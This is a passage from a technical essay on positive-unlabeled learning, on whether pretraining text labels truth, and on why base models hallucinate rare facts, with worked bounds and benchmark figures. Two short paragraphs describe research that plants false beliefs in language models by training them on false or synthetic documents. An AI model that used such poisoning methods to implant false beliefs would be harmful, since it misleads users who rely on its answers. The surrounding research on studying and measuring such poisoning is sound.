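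Diagnosis dates can also restrict the labeling model, but Weng and Engelhard recommend them only when labeling is selective and nobody can identify the features behind it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* instead assumes that the chance of a label varies more smoothly with the features than the chance of being positive does, which helps the learner tell the two apart.

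Statisticians have also developed tests for whether labeling is random. If it is, labeled positives have the same distribution of features as positives in general. The test in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) picks out the probable positives among the unlabeled examples, then assigns artificial labels at random to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The method He, Liang and Liu (2026) present in *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* doesn't require knowing α. They build several candidate sets of positives, each with a limit on the expected share of negatives, and combine the results of testing each one. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method reliably distinguished random labeling from feature-dependent labeling.

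These tests need some assumption about the classes, however, because random labeling is consistent with any records. A learner can always set c to the highest diagnosed share and attribute every lower share to fewer positives. For example, the city and rural records fit random labeling with c = 0.2 if every city patient and half of the rural patients have diabetes. So when a test rejects random labeling, that result depends on how the test identified the positives.

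### Measuring error without negatives

Given α, a learner can estimate a classifier's error rate without any labeled negatives. Suppose α is 0.3, so 300 of every 1,000 people are diabetic, and diabetics are labeled at random. A classifier accepts 90% of the labeled diabetics and 35% of a random sample of the population. Of every 1,000 people, it therefore accepts 350, including about 270 of the 300 diabetics. The other 80 are false alarms, and the classifier misses 30 diabetics, so its error rate is about 11%.

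The same subtraction works for training. Let L⁺(x) be the penalty for the classifier's prediction if x is positive and L⁻(x) the penalty if x is negative. The average penalty, or risk, is

R = α E₊[L⁺] + (1 − α) E₋[L⁻],

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over positives and negatives. The mixture equation says that (1 − α)f₋ = f − αf₊. Substituting this gives

R = α E₊[L⁺] + E[L⁻] − α E₊[L⁻],

where E is an average over the whole population. The learner can estimate every term from labeled positives and unlabeled examples. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed classifier it is correct on average over repeated samples.

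If the learner knows the propensity scores, it can also correct for biased labeling. Bekker and Davis describe a version for a single data set in which some positives are labeled. A labeled patient with a propensity of 1/4 counts as four positives and minus three negatives, because this patient represents four diabetics, and the other three are in the unlabeled pool, where the method has counted them as negatives.

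The minus sign becomes a problem when a classifier is flexible enough to memorize its training examples, because it can then accept every labeled positive and reject every unlabeled example. With α at 0.3, the formula gives this classifier an error rate of 0 + 0 − 0.3, or minus 30%, yet it may well miss every diabetic among new patients. If the penalties have no upper limit, training can keep lowering the estimate indefinitely.

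Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, corrected this by noting that the last two terms together represent the penalty on negatives, which can't be less than zero. They replaced those terms with

max{0, E[L⁻] − α E₊[L⁻]}.

The training program checks this quantity on each small batch of examples. If it falls too far below zero, the program takes a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorization. The correction makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

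To illustrate the problem, Kiryo and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. Without the correction, the network's error on new digits fell at first and then rose, while its estimated risk in training went below zero. With the correction, its final error on new digits was lower than that of a network trained on 100 labeled even digits and 50 labeled odd ones.

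Unlabeled examples can thus be more useful than a small number of labeled negatives. For models that are not too flexible, theory predicts that PU learning is likely to win when

α/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − α)/√n₋,

where n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabeled and negative examples. With the numbers from the digit experiment, the left side is 0.054 and the right side is 0.071. That network was more flexible than the theory allows, but once corrected it gave the predicted result.

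Published comparisons of PU methods often make them look more practical than they are. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that many researchers choose their settings using a validation set with labeled negatives, which could be used for training instead. The paper's benchmark selects settings using only positive and unlabeled data. One of its selection measures estimates accuracy and requires α, like the calculation for the 1,000 people above.

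Another measure, which doesn't require α, estimates AUROC (the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative) by treating every unlabeled example as negative. If 30% of the unlabeled examples are actually positive, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.78, and one with 0.8 gets 0.71. The estimates are too low, but they rank the classifiers correctly.

Wang and colleagues also found that the usual tests make an unfair comparison. Many methods assume that the unlabeled examples represent the whole population, but the tests remove the labeled positives from that population first. Among the 1,000 patients with α = 0.3 and c = 0.5, only 18% of those remaining have diabetes. Methods that assume 30% do much worse unless the tester corrects for the difference. In the benchmark, no algorithm was best on every data set and measure, and some of the early, simple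 ones did well.

### When the unlabeled examples come from elsewhere

Unlabeled examples often come from a different population than the one of interest. For example, when learning to identify genes that cause disease, the positives come from specialized studies, while the unlabeled genes may come from a list of all known genes. Lee and colleagues, who give this example, prove that such a mismatch does not prevent learning as long as the unlabeled sample covers the population of interest.

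Let D* be the true population and D the reference distribution that the unlabeled examples come from. D covers D* if, for every set of cases S,

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

for some known σ between 0 and 1 and some known q of at least 1. When q is 1, every kind of case is at least σ times as common in the reference as in the population. If half of the reference comes from the true population and the other half is irrelevant, this holds with σ = 1/2. The reference may contain plenty of irrelevant cases, but it must not leave out any kind of case that the population contains.

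Under this condition, any class of finite VC dimension is learnable, and the number of examples needed from each source is

n = Õ((VC + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)),

where VC is the VC dimension, ε is the error allowed, δ is the chance of failure and the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Poor coverage can be expensive. Halving σ multiplies the bound by 4 if q is 1 and by 16 if q is 2.

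A more obvious method would be to treat the reference examples as negatives and choose the set that makes the fewest errors. With suitable weights, this works when the reference matches the population, but it can fail when the reference includes irrelevant cases. Suppose the candidate sets are half-lines, meaning all the numbers above some point or all the numbers below it. The positive examples are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the reference examples from −2 to 2. Two situations fit:

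- The population runs from −2 to 1, and the positives are the numbers above −1.
- The population runs from −1 to 2, and the positives are the numbers below 1.

The half-lines "above −1" and "below 1" each contain all the positive examples and three-quarters of the reference, so comparing their error counts can't show which is correct. The wrong choice accepts every negative, which is a third of the population. No other method restricted to half-lines can reliably do better, because the data are the same whichever one is correct.

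The interval from −1 to 1 is right in both situations, although it is not a half-line. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues finds it by repeating the rule from the 2002 theorem. The algorithm first chooses a half-line that contains nearly all the positive examples and as few reference examples as possible, say "above −1". It then throws away the reference examples outside that half-line and chooses again. This time it chooses "below 1", which contains the fewest of the remaining reference examples. Its final answer is the overlap of all the sets it chose.

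Leaving sampling error aside, the covering condition limits how many rounds the algorithm needs. If the overlap so far wrongly accepts more than a share ε of the population, those cases make up at least (σε)^q of the reference. The true set excludes all of them, so the next set chosen must remove at least that much of the reference from the overlap. This can happen at most 1/(σε)^q times. In the half-line example, σ is 3/4 and q is 1, so reaching an error of 5% takes at most about 27 rounds.

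If the learner has several reference samples and knows only that one of them covers the population, it can run the algorithm on each and take the overlap of the results. The theorem bounds the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Lee and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, but its running time typically grows exponentially with 1/ε.

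Like the 2002 result, the theorem assumes that some set in the class separates positives from negatives perfectly and that the positive examples are a random sample of all positives. The covering condition may be just as hard to meet, because it requires collecting a reference sample that includes every common kind of negative. For example, a learner whose reference sample contained only absurd statements would not learn to reject plausible false ones.

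## Whether a text corpus is a set of positive examples

The first premise is that pretraining text carries no labels of falsehood. The theorems about positive-only learning also assume that a statement's presence in the corpus is a label of truth. Four statements about Marie Curie show why this assumption is false.

| | Written | Probably unwritten until now |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | She was born in Warsaw. | She had a pancreas. |
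| **False** | She discovered uranium. | She was born in Adelaide. |

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the uranium claim as a common misconception. Writers don't mention the pancreas because every reader takes it for granted. The unwritten column is by far the longer one because, for Curie alone, it includes thousands of statements giving the wrong birthplace and the true statements that deny them.

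If appearing in the corpus labels a statement as true, some falsehoods are labeled and most truths are not. PU learning is designed to handle unlabeled truths, but its basic set-up assumes that no falsehoods are labeled. A corpus can be read as training data for truth in at least four ways, each of which conflicts with an assumption of the theory.

| Reading of the corpus | Assumption that fails |
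|---|---|
| Every statement is true | The positive examples contain no negatives |
| True and false statements are mixed, without labels | The learner has some labeled examples |
| Trusted sources are labeled positives and the rest is unlabeled | The labels are correct and fall on a random sample of truths |
| Some passages label others, as fact-checks do | Labels come from outside the data, and the learner knows what they mean |

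### Falsehoods in real corpora

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three open pretraining corpora for documents about 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim, GPT-4o classified a sample of documents as supporting it, opposing it or doing neither. In Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte corpus, about 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, or 31% of those that took a side. The share was 61% for the claim that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer and 66% for the claim that magnets treat arthritis. These figures can't be extended to the whole corpus, because Jia and colleagues chose claims they knew to be in dispute.

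Models trained on these corpora tended to repeat a claim when a large share of the documents supported it, and this share predicted repetition better than the number of supporting documents did. None of the three models that Jia and colleagues compared in this way denied the claims about fluoride and magnets. With only 12 claims, the pattern is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect from a program that learns to match proportions in text.

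In a more direct experiment that planted falsehoods, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), eight models were trained on false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the planted answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100% of the time. The effect was much weaker in a game that used the answers indirectly, where planted choices rose by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training.

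### Two groups and no names

If we accept that the corpus mixes true and false statements and treat all of it as unlabeled, the mixture equation still holds, but we can no longer tell from the data which component is f₊, the distribution of the true statements, and which is f₋, the distribution of the false ones. Swapping the names of the two components and replacing the class prior α with 1 − α leaves the distribution of the whole corpus unchanged. This is called *label switching*.

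For example, suppose a method sorts 1,000 statements into a group of 700 and a group of 300, and the split matches the true/false boundary for 95% of them. The method's accuracy is 95% if it labels the correct group "true" and 5% if it labels the other group "true". More unlabeled statements would improve the split but wouldn't help the method choose which group to label "true".

A few labels would be enough to fix label switching. Someone who checks one randomly chosen statement will name the two classes correctly with 95% probability, and a majority vote over three statements raises that to about 99%.

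Without labels, a learner that has sorted statements into two groups could assume that people mostly write true things and call the larger group true. Whether this works depends on where the statements come from. ClaimReview is a database in which fact-checking organizations record claims and their verdicts. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye et al., 2026) reports that the fact-checkers rated more than 75% of its claims false or misleading. Calling the larger group true would therefore mislabel nearly all the claims in that database.

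All of this also assumes that the two groups are the true and the false statements, and not two topics or two styles.

### Trusted sources as labels

A developer might instead treat everything in an encyclopedia as labeled positives and the rest of the corpus as unlabeled, which gives an ordinary PU problem. Yang, Dragut and Mukherjee (2020), in *Claim Verification under Positive Unlabeled Learning*, tried a small version of this on FEVER, a collection of claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia pages. They labeled about 5,000 true claims and left about 75,000 true and 30,000 false ones unlabeled.

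The method classified 77.9% of the unlabeled claims correctly, while calling every claim true would have scored about 72%. On a separate test with equal numbers of true and false claims, it scored 68.3%, against 81.7% for a classifier that used the same language model and had labels for both classes. The positive labels helped, but the comparison with the second classifier is a little unfair because that classifier also had many more positive labels.

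The experiment was also easier than the real problem, because Yang and colleagues drew their labeled claims at random from the true ones and supplied each claim with evidence they assumed to be credible. An encyclopedia is not a random sample of truths, and some of what it contains is wrong. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 contradicted something else in Wikipedia. In one case they describe, a table dated the creation of a French dukedom 23 years too early.

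That puts the share of contradicted facts at 3.3% or more. This share differs from the error rate because it includes correct statements that a false one contradicts and leaves out errors that no other article contradicts. But it does show that even a source most people would trust is not a clean set of positive examples.

The model also isn't told which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models may learn this during training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found little sign of it in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and varied the people and institutions that the documents cited. The training worked equally well whether the documents cited real authorities,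 invented ones or none. The documents all agreed with one another, though, so the experiment didn't test whether a source's reputation matters when documents conflict.

### The closed-world assumption

Knowledge bases are the clearest example of PU learning about facts. A knowledge base stores statements in a fixed form, such as (Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics), and *knowledge-base completion* means working out which missing statements are also true. The recorded statements are the labeled positives, and every other statement that could be written in that form is unlabeled.

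The *closed-world assumption* treats every missing statement as false. Razniewski and colleagues use an example in which Curie's entry lists her physics prize and her Polish citizenship. A closed-world system correctly answers no when asked whether she was an Australian citizen, but it also answers no when asked whether she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which she did. The *open-world assumption* treats missing statements as unknown. An open-world system avoids the mistake about chemistry, but it can never answer no.

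The closed-world assumption treats every unlabeled example as negative, which Bekker and Davis call the simplest and most naive assumption in PU learning. It works for a company's list of employees, because somebody has made sure the list is complete. With an incomplete list, a classifier trained this way would still rank statements correctly if editors recorded every true statement with the same probability. But they record far more about famous people than about obscure ones, so the classifier can easily learn to treat true statements about obscure people as false.

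Local closed-world assumptions are a compromise, and *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) notes that they are common in training. In the usual version, a missing statement counts as false only if the knowledge base gives another answer to the same question. If it gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, then Adelaide counts as false. This is sound for birthplaces, because a person has only one, but it fails for awards. If the knowledge base listed only Curie's physics prize, her chemistry prize would count as false.

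So a missing statement is evidence of falsehood only when we know something about the relation or the list. Text often supplies that knowledge. For example, if a sentence gives the total number of physics laureates, we know that a correct list of that length is complete and that everyone not on it is a negative. These negatives serve the same purpose as the true denials that made detection possible in Gold's setting, without each having to be written out.

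Real knowledge bases have false entries as well as gaps. *Noisy Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Self-Training for Speculative Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats recorded statements as positives with some errors, and unrecorded statements as a mixture of true and false. This is probably the closest of these models to a text corpus, though the statements in a corpus have no fixed form.

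### What people leave out

People mostly write what they expect to be news to the reader. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the resulting gap between text and the world *reporting bias*. In about a trillion words of web text, they counted these phrases:

| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 |
| "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "my/your/his/her" eye or eyes | 18,455,030 |
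| "my/your/his/her" spleen | 47,216 |

The same text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, though the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. Gordon and Van Durme also repeat a story about Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, which at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that time.

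In PU terms, reporting bias is labeling that depends on the features, and the propensity score is the chance that someone writes a truth down. Under the probabilistic gap assumption, clearer positives are more likely to be labeled, which keeps rankings correct. Reporting bias often does the opposite, because people have less reason to write down a truth the more obvious it is. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) gives an example from color words: writers mention a color less often for objects with one typical color than for objects with several.

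Obvious facts do get into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" would be strange to write if trees didn't usually have them. A learner that only counts direct statements will miss these facts, but a better one may infer them. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large models overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

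The bias matters most for the first premise when the knowledge is negative. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the example "lions don't live in the ocean", which is true, useful and almost never written. They found that language models often failed to write valid sentences from such knowledge but could correctly answer yes-or-no questions about it. They attribute the failure partly to how rarely negative facts appear in pretraining text. The correct answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model can't learn a negative fact unless someone states it.

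People usually deny a claim in writing because somebody might believe it. Razniewski and colleagues give the examples that Switzerland is not in the European Union and that Stephen Hawking did not win a Nobel Prize. People have little reason to write that Hawking did not win Wimbledon. The few falsehoods that text explicitly denies are therefore more informative than a random sample of falsehoods, because they tend to be plausible.

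### Text that carries its own labels

Many passages mark something as false, including corrections, answer keys and sentences that begin "it is a myth that". By August 2025, the ClaimReview collection that Guo and colleagues used had 251,326 distinct claims with verdicts from professional fact-checkers. Figures from Jia and colleagues imply that about 100,000 documents in Dolma argue against a link between vaccines and autism, roughly twice as many as argue for one.

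These are labels only to a reader who understands them. Most of the words in "it is a myth that the Sun goes around the Earth" state the false claim, so a crude program can mistake it for a true one. KNEXT, a program that Gordon and Van Durme used to extract general knowledge from text, learned 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, and learned the correct version 327 times. They suggest that it may have misread sentences denying the false claim. A language model conditions on the whole sentence, so it can at least learn that different words follow "it is a myth that" and "it is a fact that".

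The labels can also be false. Anyone can write "it is a myth that vaccines are safe", and of the Dolma documents that took a side on whether the measles vaccine is safe and effective, 17% were against. A learner therefore has to decide which labels to believe. This is again the problem of separating true statements from false ones, though it may be easier if reliable sources tend to agree with each other.

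Coverage is also very uneven. Fact-checkers choose newsworthy claims, so a popular falsehood may attract thousands of refutations while a wrong birthday for a minor official attracts none. Where there are no negatives, the learner must generalize from other kinds of falsehood.

The first premise is true of the training procedure, which uses no truth labels, but false of the text. The text labels many statements as false, and its complete lists and exclusive relations imply that many others are false. A defender of the argument can still say that these labels are too patchy and unreliable to fix the boundary between true and false. That may be right, but the format of the data doesn't establish it, because it depends on how much a model can infer about unlabeled statements from labeled ones and on whether those inferences help it predict the next token.

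## Why base models err on rare facts

Some facts cannot be inferred from anything else in a corpus. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from their job, hometown or friends, so a model whose training data lacks the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

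Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model must make errors on rare facts at a minimum rate that depends mainly on how many facts the corpus states only once. They use the model's probabilities to classify statements as true or false, then show that a model that classifies badly must also generate errors.

### The Is-It-Valid test

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, such as a wrong birthday. The corpus is a sample from a distribution p that gives errors zero probability, and training on it produces the model p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the chance that a text it generates belongs to E.

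Kalai and colleagues relate err to the model's score on an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. As before, the model classifies a text x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and err_iiv is the share of items it misclassifies.

The cut-off, 1/|E|, is the probability that the test draws any particular error. The model therefore accepts a text when it assigns that text a higher probability than random sampling from the errors would. The uniformly drawn errors work like the reference sample in PU learning, but nobody has to collect them because their distribution is known.

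Statisticians call this density thresholding. It is a standard method of one-class classification, in which a program learns what normal cases look like and rejects improbable ones, such as unusual readings from a factory machine. The method needs no labeled negatives, but it treats improbable texts as false, which works only when each falsehood is rare. Popular myths break this condition. The test leaves them out by construction, because its errors are uniform and each myth gets the same tiny weight as any other error, however many people repeat it.

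### From wrong classifications to wrong statements

The proof considers the two ways in which the model can get a test item wrong.

The model may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model generates each error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The chance that the model generates an accepted error is therefore at least twice the share of the test made up of accepted errors.

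It may also reject a valid text. Valid texts are half of the test, so twice the share of the test that these mistakes make up is p(rejected), the chance that a text drawn from p is one the model rejects. Let δ be the gap between p(rejected) and p̂(rejected), the chance that the model generates a rejected text. Then p̂(rejected) is at least p(rejected) − δ. Some of the rejected texts are valid, but there are at most |V| of those, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The others are errors, which gives

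p̂(rejected errors) ≥ p(rejected) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Adding the two cases together gives the bound:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Suppose the texts in p state the birthdays of ten people equally often, and the training sample covers only eight of them. The model gives each of the eight correct statements a probability of 0.1. For each of the other two people, it spreads 0.1 evenly over all 365 dates. There are 10 valid statements and 3,640 errors, so the cut-off is 1/3,640. Each date for the two missing people has a probability of 1/3,650, just below the cut-off.

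The model therefore rejects every date for those two people, including the correct ones, which make up 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The eight accepted statements have a total probability of 0.8 under both p and p̂, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 0.003 − 0, or about 19.7%. The true error rate is 19.9%, because the model is right about those two people once in 365 times.

The Is-It-Valid test includes labeled errors, so the bound does not depend on a shortage of negative examples and does not support the second premise. The model errs here because it lacks the fact.

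### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is only useful if δ is small. δ measures *calibration*, meaning how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. δ is a much weaker check than this, because it only compares the share of real texts above a single cut-off with the share of generated texts above it.

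A model can pass this check without having learned anything. If it gives every text in V and E the same probability, that probability is below 1/|E|, so no real or generated text is above the cut-off and δ is zero. But nearly everything the model generates will be wrong.

Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p̂(x), which pushes δ toward zero. Suppose the model puts 90% of its probability on texts above the cut-off, but only 80% of real text falls above it. Multiplying the probabilities of those texts by 4/9 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the model's share to 80% and reduces its average loss by about 0.04.

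Kalai and colleagues show that this works in general. When the multiplier is 1, the loss changes with the multiplier at a rate whose magnitude is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in one direction or the other will reduce the loss, and training should find that change as long as the model is flexible enough to make it. Some direct evidence also comes from OpenAI, which found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

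The loss in this argument is an average over all the text that p could produce, not only the training sample. A model that recited its corpus word for word would never make an error if the corpus was accurate. But it would give new true statements a probability of zero, so its loss on new text would be infinite. It resembles the generator from Gold's setting that avoids mistakes by keeping to a small part of the target. It has a large δ because it never generates most of what people write.

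### Facts that appear only once

The size of err_iiv depends on how many facts are missing from the corpus. This can be estimated from the corpus itself, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If one example is removed at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the corpus is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. This share is also roughly the chance that the next example will contain a fact that the corpus lacks. For a million examples, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability.

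Kalai and colleagues call this share the *singleton rate*, sr. A birthday that appears only in one obituary is a singleton. The rate is a share of examples, not people, so if a corpus has ten birthday statements, seven for Einstein and one each for three other people, the singleton rate is 0.3, although three of the four people appear only once.

Their theorem applies to *arbitrary facts*. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of possible answers, independently of all other questions. The training examples pair questions with either the correct answer or "I don't know". For any method of training on N examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

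err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The proof relies on training data that omits a person's birthday being the same whatever the birthday was. We can therefore imagine choosing the birthday after training. Suppose the model's classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates for this person. It then has a 73% chance of rejecting the correct date, and on average it accepts 27% of the wrong ones. Correct and wrong dates have equal weight in the test, so its expected error rate is 50%. The result is the same if it accepts 10 dates or 300. Missing facts thus contribute half their share to err_iiv and their full share to 2 · err_iiv, and that share is close to sr.

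For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. If the singleton rate is 0.2, the bound depends heavily on the number of examples:

| Training examples | Sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 330,000 | 0.194 | about 0 |

The popular version of the result is that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear only once in its training data. This is a good approximation for very large samples. With a million training examples, the proven minimum error rate is below 10%, and with a few hundred thousand, the proof gives no minimum.

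The bound is also nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple method that memorizes every answer in the training data. For a new question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. This method is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most 20.1%. So the lowest error rate a calibrated model can be sure of reaching in this case is between 18.0% and 20.1%.

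An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), was weaker because its bound included a term equal to 300 times the number of facts divided by the number of possible hallucinations. With 364 wrong dates for every correct one, that term is 0.82, which is too large for the bound to be informative about birthdays. The bound could apply only to facts with far more wrong versions, such as dissertation titles. When Kalai and colleagues tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama on the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each model invented a different one.

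### Errors that the bound does not force

The theorem assumes that the answer to one question gives no information about any other, but many facts follow a pattern. For example, a model can learn the rule for addition from other sums without ever seeing "17 + 38 = 55". The proof does not apply to such facts, because the known ones help to predict the missing ones.

Models sometimes fail on patterned facts as well, but for a different reason. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. The model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model makes the same prediction for both and will be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. More data would not help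 this model, but a model that uses more of the preceding words could easily get both sentences right.

Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, DeepSeek-V3's failure was not due to a gap in the data.

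The theorem does not force errors on facts that the corpus repeats, either. Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong.

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. But it would have a large δ, so pretraining is unlikely to produce it. A calibrated base model says "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and people mostly write about things they know. Someone writing an obituary has the date of birth at hand and has no reason to express doubt. The base model copies that confident tone even when it hasn't learned the date. Further training can change this, for instance by penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know".

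A model's probabilities can still help separate true from false when its error rate is high. In the example with ten people, the model ranks the correct date above every wrong one for the eight people in the sample. For the other two, the correct date ties with all the wrong ones. If we pair the correct date with each wrong date and count a tie as half, the correct date ranks higher in 90% of pairs on average across the ten people, even though the model errs 20% of the time.

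We can also tell from the probabilities which birthdays are missing. If we ask this model about one of the eight people, it gives a single date nearly all the probability. If we ask about either of the others, no date gets more than 0.3%. Answering only when some date has a probability above one half would therefore remove all the errors. This rule would work less well for real models, which don't guess so evenly and can word the same answer in many ways. But the theorem concerns samples from p̂, not what someone could work out from p̂.

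### Experiments with rare and repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 records, some of them repeated, and had it generate 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

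The theory does not require the hallucination rate to equal the singleton rate, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate in these experiments. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide to what should affect hallucination and did not test the inequality itself.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these simulations as evidence that novelty in the training set drives hallucination, as the theory predicts. But the bigram results are weaker evidence than they appear. After producing "drama", a bigram model chooses a year based only on that word, so it easily joins the beginning of one drama's record to the end of another's. It would do this even if every record appeared a hundred times. In a sample of fixed size, more singletons also mean more distinct records to mix up, which could produce the same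 upward line. These errors are more like the trigram model's errors with "his" and "her" than like errors about a birthday missing from the data.

The second set of experiments avoids much of this problem by using transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which can take all the preceding text into account. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small, older models (two from Google's T5 family and two versions of GPT-2) on invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, while the number of training examples stayed the same.

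Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled facts more accurately. The faster learning agrees with earlier work that Miao and Kearns cite, which found that models learn facts sooner when a few are very common and most are rare.

They also tested the role of calibration. With the singleton rate fixed at about 28%, they trained the smaller T5 model as usual for two-thirds of the run. Then they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, which made the model overconfident about those examples. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as completing "[Name]'s birthday is", stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but hallucination remained high.

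The effect depended on the type of model. In both versions of GPT-2, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate. More miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the actual rate can still rise.

Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write freely and counting false statements, so a model could improve its score by writing more often about the people whose biographies it had seen repeatedly. They acknowledge that repetition may bias a model toward the repeated facts. Part of the gain may therefore come from a loss of breadth, as in the theory of language generation, and that part would not help a user who asks about someone obscure.

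### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The models that most people use have had a great deal of training after pretraining, so their error rates do not test the theorem directly. They do show how much a model's behavior on missing facts can vary. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that measures both how many facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark and defines the hallucination rate as

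incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and unanswered questions. These figures are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

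| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | not given | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |

Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The 59% in the last row is not the share of facts that GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark with only 1.7 billion parameters.

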